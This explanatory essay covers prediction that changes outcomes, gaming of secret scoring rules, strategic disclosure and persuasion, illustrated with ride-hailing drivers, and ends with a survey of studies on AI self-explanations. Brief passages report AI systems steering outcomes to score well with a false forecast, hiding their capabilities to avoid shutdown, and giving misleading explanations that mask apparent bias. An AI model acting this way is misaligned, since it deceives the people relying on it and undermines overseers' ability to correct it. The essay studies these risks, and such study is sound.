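With 100 tests and a million rounds, the company can be 99 percent sure that no error exceeds about 0.022. The computing time grows only polynomially. Perdomo finds that the task is often about as easy as ordinary prediction, where forecasts don't affect the outcome.

The theorem assumes that predictions change people's outcomes but not their features, so it doesn't cover a driver who turns down trips to change her record. Farina and Perdomo allow predictions to change both, but aim for a different goal, performative stability. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its use produces, so a company that retrained it on that data would have no reason to change it.

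Randomising makes stability much easier to achieve. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding a single stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. Computer scientists doubt that there is an efficient way to find one. The difficulty begins when people respond just strongly enough that retraining might not settle down. But Farina and Perdomo show that a company can reach stability efficiently, however people respond, by randomising over models from standard learning algorithms.

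### True forecasts that say very little

Morgenstern's argument is therefore a weak reason for keeping forecasts secret. But a forecast that stays true can still become less useful to the platform. Suppose a driver who hears no forecast accepts an offer of 6 with probability 0.9. If the platform tells her she will accept with probability p, she accepts with probability 0.9 − 0.5p. A forecast of 60 percent then comes true, but the platform gets six accepted trips in ten instead of the nine it would get if she hadn't heard the forecast.

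Perdomo proves that, in the worst case, a forecast can pass every smooth test and explain none of the variation in outcomes. To adapt his example to drivers, suppose a platform tells each driver how likely she is to quit this year. If it tells her 50 percent or less, her real chance is one percentage point higher than that, and if it tells her more than 50 percent, her real chance is one point lower.

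No single number comes true, but the platform can mix forecasts of 50 percent with forecasts very slightly above it. About half the drivers then quit, as predicted. But because every driver is told almost the same thing, the forecasts don't show which of them will leave. The average squared error is 0.25, the highest possible for any forecast in this example. The error would be only 0.01 if the platform told every driver that she had no chance of quitting, since 1 percent would then quit, or that she was certain to quit, since 99 percent would.

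The last two forecasts are equally accurate, although nearly all the drivers stay under one and leave under the other. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways for a company to reduce its prediction error. It can learn, by fitting its predictions better to people as they are, or steer, by changing people so that they become easier to predict.

An AI system trained only for accuracy may learn to steer outcomes even if nobody intended it. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, notes that such a system gains both from being accurate and from making the outcome more predictable. Suppose a driver's chance of quitting is 0.2 + 0.5p when the system announces p. Announcing 40 percent is correct and has an expected squared error of 0.24. Announcing 0 is false, since 20 percent of drivers will still quit, but its expected error is only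 0.20, so it scores better. The false forecast also makes drivers more likely to stay, but if they responded differently, the best-scoring forecast could harm them.

### Choosing which forecast comes true

Sometimes any one of several predictions would come true if announced, and the forecaster can choose between them. This is common when people copy one another. Palacio-Vera calls such people "trackers" and gives the example of bank runs, in which customers rush to withdraw their money because they expect others to.

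A strike can work in the same way. Suppose drivers join a strike only if they expect enough others to join. If they are told that a share p will strike, the share who actually do is 3p² − 2p³. A forecast of 40 percent would then be wrong, because only about 35 percent would strike after hearing it, but forecasts of 0, 50 and 100 percent would all come true. A platform that wanted to avoid a strike would announce that nobody would join, and drivers who later checked its record would find that the forecast had been accurate.

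Accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster is neutral. To spot the problem, drivers would have to know that a different forecast would also have come true, but the platform's record contains only the forecasts it announced. If a union announced that everyone would strike and drivers believed it, its forecast would be just as accurate. The outcome then depends on whose forecast drivers trust, and the platform has a clear advantage because it speaks to every driver through an app.

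Performative power measures how much a company can change people's behaviour in this way. *Performative Power* (2022) introduced the idea, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define it as

P = max over f in F of the average over u in U of E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ].

F is the set of changes the company could make to its system, and U is the group of people affected. For each person u, z(u) is her current data, z_f(u) is her data after change f, and dist is the distance between the two. If a platform could make two changes to its dispatch rule, one shifting drivers' weekly hours by an average of 2 and the other by an average of 6, its power over their hours would be 6, the larger of the two averages.

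Outsiders can estimate a platform's influence without understanding its algorithm. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange search results at random, and found that consistently moving a site down from the top position could affect as much as 66 percent of the traffic it gets there. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use this figure to estimate Google's power over a rival shopping site. They suppose that 80 percent of the site's search traffic comes through Google, and that 70 percent of those visits happen when the site is in the top two results. To be cautious, they reduce the 66 percent effect by a fifth. Multiplying 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 gives about 0.30, so Google could influence roughly 30 percent of the site's search traffic.

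Under some technical conditions, the amount a company can gain by steering people is also at most a constant times its performative power, P, so a company with no performative power can only learn about people as they are. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and being able to personalise its predictions increases that power. Outside options reduce it, and two companies that offer perfect substitutes have none.

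Real platforms are rarely perfect substitutes, especially if a driver loses her ratings when she switches. But a driver who can easily leave for a rival has some protection against steering, even if neither platform tells her anything about its forecasts.

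## What happens to disclosure when both sides act strategically

Companies often defend secrecy by saying that people would game any rule they knew. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school well, so an admissions office might want to use it. But parents who knew this could fill an attic with unread books, and the number would then predict very little. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

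Hardt and colleagues don't think secrecy reliably solves the problem, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes a German campaign that collected data from the public to reverse-engineer SCHUFA's secret credit-scoring formula. A company therefore often has to choose between disclosing its rule and having people guess at it.

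### Raising a score to reach a threshold

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules applied to people who change their behaviour in response to the rule. In Hardt and colleagues' model, the decision-maker first publishes a rule f, which gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A person with features x then changes them to whichever y gives her the highest value of

f(y) − c(x, y),

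where c is the cost of the change. Being accepted instead of rejected is a gain of 2, so she changes her features only if that costs less than 2. The decision-maker wants to accept the people who were qualified before they changed anything.

Suppose a platform wants to offer airport trips only to reliable drivers. Drivers' honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a driver is reliable if her honest score is 60 or more. A driver can also buy points, for example by paying friends to book short trips and give her five stars. Each point costs her 0.1, and access to airport trips is worth 2, so she will buy up to 20 points to get it.

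If the platform publishes a threshold of 60, every driver above 40 qualifies, and the platform is wrong about 20 percent of drivers. If it publishes a threshold of 80, only drivers above 60 find it worth reaching, and the platform is right about everyone. The platform can publish its rule without losing accuracy if it sets the threshold to allow for gaming.

This accuracy comes at the expense of reliable drivers. A reliable driver with an honest score of 65 has to spend 1.5 on fake points to get something worth 2 that she deserved anyway. Researchers call the average amount that qualified people have to spend the social burden of a rule. In this example it is 0.5, because half of the reliable drivers spend an average of 1 and the rest spend nothing.

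The platform also has to know what points cost. If some drivers could buy them at half price, they would buy up to 40, and a threshold of 80 would admit some drivers with honest scores just above 40. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to design a nearly optimal rule when costs have a fairly simple structure, such as a fixed price per book. They proved that for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists. They also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where the approach beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the rule only a little and the cost estimates were quite inaccurate.

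### When people have to guess the rule

Suppose the platform keeps its threshold of 80 secret, and drivers compare notes and conclude that it is 78. This is a good guess, wrong only for the 2 percent of drivers who score between 78 and 80. But every driver between 58 and 78 buys just enough points to reach 78, and the platform turns them all away. Those between 78 and 80 think they are safe, buy nothing and also fail. The platform therefore rejects every reliable driver between 60 and 80, and its error rises from zero to 20 percent.

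Ghalme and colleagues call this increase the price of opacity. If f is the company's rule and f̂ is people's estimate of it, then

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

where err(f, f̂) is the share of people the company gets wrong when it uses f and they respond to f̂. The price depends on the rule and on which way people misjudge it.

| Real threshold | Threshold drivers believe in | Share of drivers the platform gets wrong | Price of opacity |
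|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 0% | – |
| 80 | 78 | 20% | 20 points |
| 80 | 82 | 2% | 2 points |
| 60 | 60 | 20% | – |
| 60 | 58 | 0% | −20 points |

With a threshold of 60, secrecy helps the platform because unreliable drivers stop just short of it. Secrecy can therefore rescue a company that did not account for gaming, but it can badly hurt one that did.

Ghalme and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees a positive price. Let E be the set of people whose outcome depends on whether they respond to the real rule or to their estimate. Secrecy makes the company less accurate whenever

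P(E) > 2 err(f*, f*) + 2ε,

where f* is the best possible published rule and ε is how much worse the company's own published rule would do. The right-hand side is simply twice the error the company would make if it published its rule. Secrecy reverses the outcome for everyone in E. This corrects a mistake if the published rule would have been wrong about that person, and creates one if it would have been right. Secrecy can't correct more mistakes than the published rule would have made, so once E is more than twice that size, it must create more than it corrects. With a threshold of 80, E contains 20 percent of drivers and the published rule makes no mistakes, so the condition holds.

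The set E consists of people who would be accepted under the published rule but rejected under the secret one, which harms those who are qualified. Ghalme and colleagues simulated the effect of secrecy using 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper. Each simulated applicant saw some past decisions, estimated the rule and adjusted details such as available credit. Secrecy raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw only a few decisions, and by about 4 points even when each saw 4,096. When applicants saw few decisions, roughly half of the creditworthy ones who would have passed a published rule failed the secret one.

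People with few useful contacts did worst. One simulated user would have got her loan if she had changed nothing. But the lender had turned down all but one of her contacts, so she formed a distorted idea of the rule, changed her application to fit it and was rejected.

These results assume that the company designs its rule as if everyone knew it. Ghalme and colleagues show that a company that knew exactly how people would guess the rule could allow for their guesses. A platform that experiments on its drivers may come fairly close to knowing this, so a managing side that already predicts people well probably loses less by keeping its rule secret. The argument against secrecy is stronger for a lender that sees each applicant once.

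Secrecy also slows a company down when it is still learning which rule to use. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. Each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it, so a γ close to 1 means a long memory. In some cases, hiding the rule multiplies the company's worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

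The reason is that people keep responding to rules the company has dropped. Suppose a company has used a bad rule for a long time and then finds the right one. With γ at 0.9, the new rule outweighs the old one only after seven rounds, and with γ at 0.99, only after 69. Until then, the company can keep making mistakes even with the right rule.

In other cases the factor is k, the largest number of honest profiles that people could alter to look the same. People who are guessing may change their features even when they gain nothing by it. If the company wrongly rejects one of them, it can't tell which of the k profiles she started with, so it learns little from the mistake. Shao and colleagues' bounds describe the worst case and assume that some rule would classify everyone correctly, so the average company would probably lose less.

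### Telling people part of the rule

A company can also publish part of its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) considers people who start with beliefs about the rule, and a company that can truthfully narrow down the possibilities. Partial disclosure sometimes works better than publishing everything or nothing.

For example, suppose the platform's threshold is fixed at 70, and drivers think any value from 50 to 90 is equally likely. If the platform publishes the threshold, unreliable drivers with scores between 50 and 60 get in, an error of 10 percent. If it says nothing, each extra point raises a driver's chance of getting in by one in 40, which is worth 0.05 but costs 0.1. Nobody buys points, so reliable drivers between 60 and 70 fail, again an error of 10 percent. But if the platform says only that the threshold is between 65 and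 80, each point in that range is worth about 0.13, more than it costs. Every driver above 60 then buys enough to reach 80, and the platform makes no mistakes.

The drivers pay as much as they would if the threshold really were 80, and those who already had 70 points buy points they don't need. Vagueness can waste even more effort. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, on a scale from 0 to 200, applicants are qualified at 190 and need 200 to pass, but mostly believe that 180 is enough. If the organisation says only that the threshold is either 180 or 200, it classifies every applicant correctly, compared with 55 percent if it publishes the threshold. But 45 percent of applicants work their way up to 180 and fail.

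Cohen and colleagues prove that full disclosure minimises the share of qualified people who fail, provided that people differ on a single scale and the threshold is at least as high as the level that makes someone qualified. Under the same conditions, disclosing nothing never lets in more unqualified people than full disclosure does. How much a company should disclose therefore depends partly on which mistake is worse. An airline hiring pilots might reasonably worry more about letting in unqualified people, but it is less clear why a platform assigning airport trips should.

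Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, suggest that a regulator could limit how vague a company may be. In their model, a company announces several possible rules and privately chooses one, like an employer who says an interview will cover either problem-solving or algorithms. Applicants prepare for the worst case, so they make an effort only if they can pass under every possible rule.

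In one simulation, accuracy rose from 88.4 percent with a single known rule to 99.2 percent with three possible rules. In another, the burden on qualified people first fell as the number of possible rules grew, then rose moderately. But when Hikri and Rosenfeld took a rule designed for full disclosure and made it vague afterwards, its accuracy soon fell to 50 percent, no better than chance. A company that designs its rule for full disclosure and later hides details may therefore hurt itself as well as its applicants.

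### Buying books and reading them

The gaming objection also treats every response to a rule as cheating. Hardt and colleagues count an acceptance as correct only if the person was qualified before she changed anything, so accepting a driver who became qualified by becoming more reliable would count as a mistake. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, among others, have studied models in which effort can make people more qualified.

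Publishing part of a rule can work better than keeping it secret when people can satisfy that part only by doing the job better. Suppose drivers can raise their scores only by cancelling fewer trips. If the platform publishes a threshold of 60, drivers who score between 40 and 60 improve enough to reach it, and the share of reliable drivers rises from 40 to 60 percent. Secrecy would lose much of this gain, because drivers wouldn't know what to improve. A company thus has good reason to publish those parts of a rule. Its case for secrecy is stronger for signals like the number of books in a home, which are useful only while people don't know they count.

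Whether a company should keep its prediction rule secret also depends on what it is predicting. Detecting drunk drivers accurately protects passengers, so most people would want to stop drivers from gaming the test. But in the trip example, a low-cost driver who refuses an offer of 6 to look like a high-cost one is both gaming the platform's prediction and bargaining over her pay. The platform would predict less accurately if drivers understood its rule, but that is a poor reason to keep the rule secret from them.

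### What silence should tell people

The managing side also chooses strategically what to reveal. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under some conditions, companies should disclose everything even if no law requires it.

Suppose five platforms pay 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 an hour, and each can either prove its figure or say nothing. If all stay silent, drivers expect the average, 14. The platforms that pay 16 and 18 do better by proving their figures. Drivers then expect an average of 12 from the three that are still silent, so the one that pays 14 proves its figure too. That leaves an average of 11, so the platform that pays 12 does the same. Drivers can now tell that the last silent platform pays 10. Economists call this unraveling.

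The same reasoning applies to the value of a trip, except that the platform wants it to look low. If a trip were worth only 10, the platform would want to prove it to a driver who was asking for more. If the platform won't disclose the value, she should suspect that it is high. A union could make this a bargaining rule and treat every undisclosed value as the highest plausible one.

Unraveling happens only if companies can't lie and can prove their claims cheaply. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009) discusses, among other topics, the link between testing costs and how much sellers reveal. Some facts are also impossible to prove. In Mohseni's model, capable AI systems hide their capability to avoid a shutdown, and a system that really was weak could hardly prove that it lacked a skill.

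Unraveling also requires drivers to be sure that the company has the information. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that it can stop when they aren't. Suppose half of the platforms have never worked out their hourly pay. A silent platform might then be hiding a low figure or might have no figure to disclose. Drivers who reason correctly expect it to pay about 13.1, so platforms that know they pay 10 or 12 stay silent, and only those that know they pay 14 or more disclose. A company benefits from the same doubt when it says nobody knows how its algorithm sets pay. A legal duty to measure pay and keep records would remove this excuse, even without a duty to publish.

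People also have to be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game in which a sender could reveal information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed favourable information, withheld unfavourable information, and predicted fairly accurately how receivers would react. But many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on how they had done.

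Drivers get feedback on their own pay every week, so they may become suspicious faster than people in a laboratory. They get much less feedback on hidden rules, because they rarely learn what a platform left out. A column on the economics site VoxEU argues that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". One cheap way to do this would be an official list of platforms with a blank beside each one that refused to state its pay. Unlike a duty to disclose, the list would rely on drivers being suspicious of the blanks.

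### A truthful test that helps only the prosecutor

Even if people notice everything, a company can still choose what information to produce. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow study someone who decides what to investigate and must report the result honestly. Their example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two mistakes equally bad.

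The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. Without more evidence, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If the prosecutor runs a perfect test, the judge convicts 30 percent. He can get more convictions with a less accurate test, which points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, this test points to guilt for 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge convicts all 60, because she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

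| | Test points to guilt | Test points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

The judge knows exactly how the test works. When it points to guilt, the defendant is guilty half the time, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 of every 100 defendants, although she knows that 70 are innocent. The prosecutor can avoid relying on an exact tie by having the test clear one more innocent defendant. The judge then strictly prefers to convict, and he still gets 59 convictions. No test could get him more than 60, because at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty and only 30 of the 100 are.

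With this test, the judge correctly convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent people, so she is right about 70 percent of defendants. She also convicts 30 innocent people. Without the test, she would acquit everyone, including those 30, and would still be right 70 percent of the time. The prosecutor told her nothing false and she interpreted the results correctly, but the test did not make her decisions more accurate overall.

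A platform could do the same to its drivers. Suppose 30 percent of trips would earn a driver 5, and the rest would lose her 5 after fuel and the empty drive back. The app marks every good trip as "recommended", along with three in every seven bad ones, and the platform publishes these proportions. A driver who accepts the recommended trips breaks even on average, just as she would if she refused every trip. If she could recognise the good trips, she would accept only 30 of every 100 offers and earn 150. With the label, the platform gets 60 accepted trips instead, and it could satisfy a law that only required it to explain the label truthfully and clearly.

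### What the prosecutor gains by knowing the judge

The economist Robertson finds that the prosecutor's strategy depends on knowing precisely how averse the judge is to convicting innocent people. Robertson considers a judge who is especially averse. If a correct verdict is worth 1 to her, freeing a guilty person is worth 0 and convicting an innocent one is worth −2, she needs to be 75 percent sure of guilt before she convicts. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, the prosecutor can then get at most 40 convictions, because the 30 guilty people must make up at least 75 percent of those convicted.

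Suppose the prosecutor is equally likely to face this strict judge or the original one, and can't tell them apart. A test designed for the original judge gets 60 convictions from her but none from the strict one, an average of 30. A test designed for the strict judge gets 40 from either, so he chooses that test. If he could tell which judge he faced, he would get 60 from the original judge and 40 from the strict one, an average of 50.

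The original judge benefits because the prosecutor doesn't know how easily she is convinced. He gives her a test designed for someone harder to convince, which wrongly implicates only 10 innocent people, so she is right 90 percent of the time instead of 70 percent. She gains like the low-cost driver who got 9 because the platform couldn't tell that she would accept 6. With a better model of the judge, the prosecutor could take that advantage away without lying.

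The prosecutor also needs to know what the judge believes before the test. If she knew that only 25 percent of defendants were guilty, an incriminating result from the test designed for 30 percent would leave her about 44 percent sure of guilt, and she would never convict. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), Rosenthal studies an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's initial belief and has to design a test that works well without that knowledge. A platform that records which labels each driver has seen, and how the driver responded, would have less need for such caution.

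Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, study firms and political campaigns that use personal data to choose which facts to show each person. They find that this tailored disclosure can benefit both sides. A driver, for example, might well prefer to hear about trips near her home. The effects depend on competition, on whether people are wary of the data collection and on whether firms can set personalized prices. Many drivers have few platforms to choose from and already get personalized prices, so they have more reason to worry than shoppers who can easily go elsewhere.

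In a forum post also called *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economist Tadepalli connects the prosecutor example to worries about persuasive AI. The mathematics is the same whoever designs the test, but an AI system that talked to millions of people could learn what would persuade each of them.

### Letting the judge order the test

The judge would be helped a great deal by choosing the test herself, since she would choose one that separated the guilty from the innocent. A duty to tell the truth or to explain the test wouldn't help her. For drivers, choosing the test would mean that their representatives decided which facts the app showed with each offer, such as the pay, the distance and the destination. Drivers could then pick out the 30 good trips, and the platform would have to pay more for the other 70 or leave those passengers waiting.

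The duty to disclose would have to cover facts the platform had chosen not to collect. The prosecutor's power comes from deciding what to investigate, and he would keep that power if he only had to hand over existing records. For instance, if the platform had never measured how long drivers wait outside restaurants for food orders, the drivers' representatives would need the right to make it start measuring.

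A weaker duty would require the platform to show every driver the same information in the same form. The platform would then be like the prosecutor who can't tell which judge he is facing. The duty would help drivers who are easy to persuade, because they would get information good enough to persuade the others. It wouldn't help the drivers who are hardest to persuade, and it would also prevent useful tailoring.

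The judge could also protect herself by committing to a stricter standard than her own. If she announced that she would convict only when 90 percent sure, and the prosecutor believed her, his best test would wrongly implicate about 3 innocent people, and she would be right almost 97 percent of the time. But she would find it hard to keep her word when a test left her 80 percent sure, because she would then rather convict. Drivers who agreed to ignore the "recommended" label until nine in ten recommended trips were good would likewise be tempted to break their agreement. They would need to know very little about how the platform chose the trips, since they could keep their own tally of good and bad ones.

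Some of the information that representatives asked for would help people cheat. A platform could reasonably refuse to tell drivers exactly how it detects fake bookings, and instead show the method to an expert bound to secrecy. It would have a much weaker case for refusing to say whether turning down a trip lowers the next offer.

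## How well AI systems and people predict each other today

A platform gains from tailoring its offers to individual drivers only if it predicts them well. Researchers have recently measured how well AI systems predict individual people and, in separate studies, how well people and other AI systems predict an AI system's answers. The results show what makes prediction easier or harder in each direction, but they don't provide a single figure for the knowledge gap.

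### Predicting one person's answers

*General Decision Models* (2026) compared how well AI systems predict survey answers, testing each on the same 277,500 pairs of respondents and questions. Each system received a respondent's demographic profile and had to predict which answer that person gave to a sociological question. The most accurate, a version of the language model DeepSeek that reasons before answering, was right 40.4 percent of the time. A model built only to choose between options was right 39.9 percent of the time and took about 8 seconds per answer, compared with 212 for DeepSeek.

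Whether 40 percent accuracy is good depends on how varied people's answers are. If a question has five equally popular answers, guessing is right 20 percent of the time. If 40 percent of people give the same answer, a program that always picks it is right 40 percent of the time without using any information about the individual. Either way, the systems were wrong about most answers, so demographic facts alone seem to be a poor guide to what one person thinks.

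A ride-hailing company has much better data than that, because it has seen each driver make the same kind of choice hundreds of times. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes earlier work in which a language model trained on a long-running American survey predicted people's missing answers well, but did less well on questions that had not been in the survey. Another model, trained on individual choices from many psychology experiments, could predict the choices of people outside its training data. By analogy, the company should be able to predict fairly easily whether a driver will accept an ordinary airport trip, but should find it harder to predict whether she would join a strike if drivers had never held one before.

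A more detailed description of a person doesn't always help a language model predict them. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026), which assesses language models as a supplement to real survey respondents, cites work on why richer personas still fail to reproduce individuals faithfully. Language models also react to wording changes that don't affect people's answers, according to research reviewed in *Probable but Not Valid*.

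A system can also be good at predicting a group and bad at predicting its members, or the reverse. Suppose 60 of 100 drivers prefer day shifts and 40 prefer nights. A system that predicts "days" for everybody is right about 60 drivers but misses that anyone prefers nights. A system that predicts "days" for 60 drivers chosen at random and "nights" for the other 40 gets the split right but is right about only 52 drivers on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that instructions that made a model agree with more individuals could make its overall distribution of answers less accurate. A platform needs the split to plan shifts but needs to be right about each driver to set individual pay, and a good score on one is weak evidence about the other.

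### A test with and without an explanation

Researchers studying how well people can predict AI systems mostly measure simulatability, which is how well an observer given an explanation can predict a system's answers to new inputs. In the usual test, the observer sees a question, the system's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts how the system will answer the changed version. The observer then sees the system's explanation of its original answer and predicts again. A prediction is correct if it matches the system's answer, even if that answer is wrong. If A₁ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and A₂ is the share with it, the gain is A₂ − A₁.

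In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran this test with 28 volunteers. They used GPT-4, now an old model, and yes-or-no puzzles such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They changed each of 50 questions in seven ways, for example by replacing a key word or adding a relevant fact.

The volunteers predicted 61.4 percent of GPT-4's answers correctly without explanations and 63.4 percent with them. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. Some of that increase may have come from looking at the question again, but the result is still worrying. A driver who became this much more confident about how a platform would treat her, but hardly any better at predicting it, might take risks she would otherwise have avoided.

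The volunteers also wrote down their reasoning. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. They helped less when the new question changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered. Sometimes explanations were persuasive but misleading. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

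The explanations also looked more or less useful depending on how Hong and Roth had changed the questions. With explanations, accuracy rose by 6 points on questions with an added fact but fell by 2 points on questions rewritten by the older model GPT-3.5. A company that chose its own test questions could therefore make its explanations look better than they are.

AI judges gained far more from the same kind of explanation, about 15 points for a strong judge and 31 for a weak one. They could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. On questions people also answered, an AI judge matched their predictions only about 60 percent of the time. This is a reason for caution about the larger studies, which use AI observers because they are cheaper than volunteers.

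### Explanations that help other models

The most encouraging results come from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. For example, a model would read a short description of a patient, decide whether the patient had heart disease and explain why. Five other AI models then predicted its decision about a real patient from the same dataset who differed from the first in at most two respects, such as age and cholesterol. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics.

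They measured what share of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

(A₂ − A₁) / (1 − A₁).

If observers' accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, they gain 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30 percent. Across the 18 models, explanations produced between 11 and 37 percent of the possible improvement, or roughly 4 to 11 points of accuracy. They worked best for diabetes cases, at 43 percent, and worst for moral dilemmas, at 6 percent.

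Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The substitutes were nearly as useful. For the GPT-5 family, for example, the models' own explanations produced 35.9 percent of the possible improvement and the substitutes produced 31.7 percent. The difference suggests that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack, but most of the benefit came from having any sensible explanation. A union might therefore get useful explanations from an independent model, though they would probably be less useful if the platform's system relied on patterns that the independent model had never encountered.

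Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and explained that, when the numbers were equal, its principle was not to intervene. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 made the car swerve into the men.

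The broader pattern doesn't suggest that models mostly mislead to hide prejudice, although this case looks like concealed bias. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common for pairs of people who differed in education or occupation, but not for pairs who differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues think models mainly struggle to put complicated criteria into words. None of these models had an obvious reason to mislead anyone, but a pricing system trained to keep drivers content might have one.

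### Explaining behaviour that nobody expected

The results are much less encouraging for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated investigator that reads 30 of a model's responses to the same prompt and picks out an unexpected behaviour. It then changes the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new responses to each version and counts how often the behaviour still occurs.

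In one case, a short piece of code produced random numbers, and Google's model Gemma gave the wrong range for them in 26 of 30 responses. The error came from the names of two of the code's inputs, "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues then asked AI observers to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. They tested explanations from a small and a large version of Qwen. Before any special training, observers who read the explanations did no better than those who read only the conversation. They then trained both models on the investigator's reports, so that the models would give the kind of explanation that experiments had supported. The new explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations were specific, confident and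 often wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues got better results from a simpler kind of training, in which the models learned only to answer yes or no when asked whether a change to the prompt would change their behaviour. Both models became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 was when it read the same conversations, though Opus is a much stronger model than the smaller Qwen.

They also trained one small model on records of another's behaviour, and it predicted the other model as well as that model predicted itself. So they found no sign of the self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues reported. This suggests that, for outsiders, enough records of a system's behaviour can be as useful as the system's own account.

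### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Who predicted | What they predicted | What explanations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Roth | 28 people | GPT-4's yes-or-no answers | 2 points |
| Hong and Roth | Two AI judges | Yes-or-no answers of GPT-4 and two other models | About 15 and 31 points |
| Mayne and colleagues | Five AI models | Decisions about cases with a few listed features | 4 to 11 points |
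| Karvonen and colleagues | Five AI models | Whether a changed prompt would change odd behaviour | Nothing before training, mixed results after |

The biggest difference is probably the task, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest. A patient's record has only a few features, so an explanation that mentions age and cholesterol covers many of the changes an observer will see. The automated investigator looked for surprising behavior, and the obvious explanation of such behavior is often wrong. In another of its cases, a model had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and always chose *Phineas and Ferb*. Its written reasoning mentioned the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

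This matters because people mostly ask for explanations when something surprises them. A driver is more likely to ask why her offers suddenly fell than why they are the same as last week's.

Strong observers also have less to gain, since they already predict well from the conversation alone. The kind of explanation matters too. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), an AI judge predicted how three models would answer questions about short passages. Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while seeing an explanation written after the answer raised it by 3 to 4. Karvonen and colleagues asked for explanations after the answer. Mayne and colleagues varied the order, so some of their models explained before answering.

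The same experiment gives reason to be wary of explanations that sound good. Quoting the sentence that most influenced the model improved the judge's predictions by 10 to 17 points, but naming the most influential word barely helped and sometimes made them worse. When Hong and Roth had a language model rewrite the evidence as a more fluent explanation, the gain shrank to about 2 points. One model's reasoning also helped the judge predict other models, so much of its value came from information about the passage rather than about that particular model.

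Randomness makes all these tests harder. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers, and different explanations, to the same prompt. One failed prediction is therefore poor evidence that an explanation was false. But randomness can't account for most of the failures. For one version of Gemma, Mayne and colleagues estimated that a perfect observer could have achieved 91 percent of the possible improvement despite the randomness, compared with the 35 percent achieved with explanations.

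### Making the description match the behaviour

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) directly trained a model's descriptions of itself. They began with a small version of Meta's Llama, which said it would refuse requests that encourage discrimination but complied when asked to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers.

One training method has the model describe its policy in one conversation and respond to a request in another, then rewards it when the two match. When the descriptions were trained to fit the behaviour, an outside AI auditor's success at predicting refusals rose from 36 to 92 percent. Training the behaviour instead cut the model's failure rate on a test of harmful requests from 15 to 0.5 percent, without many more refusals of harmless ones.

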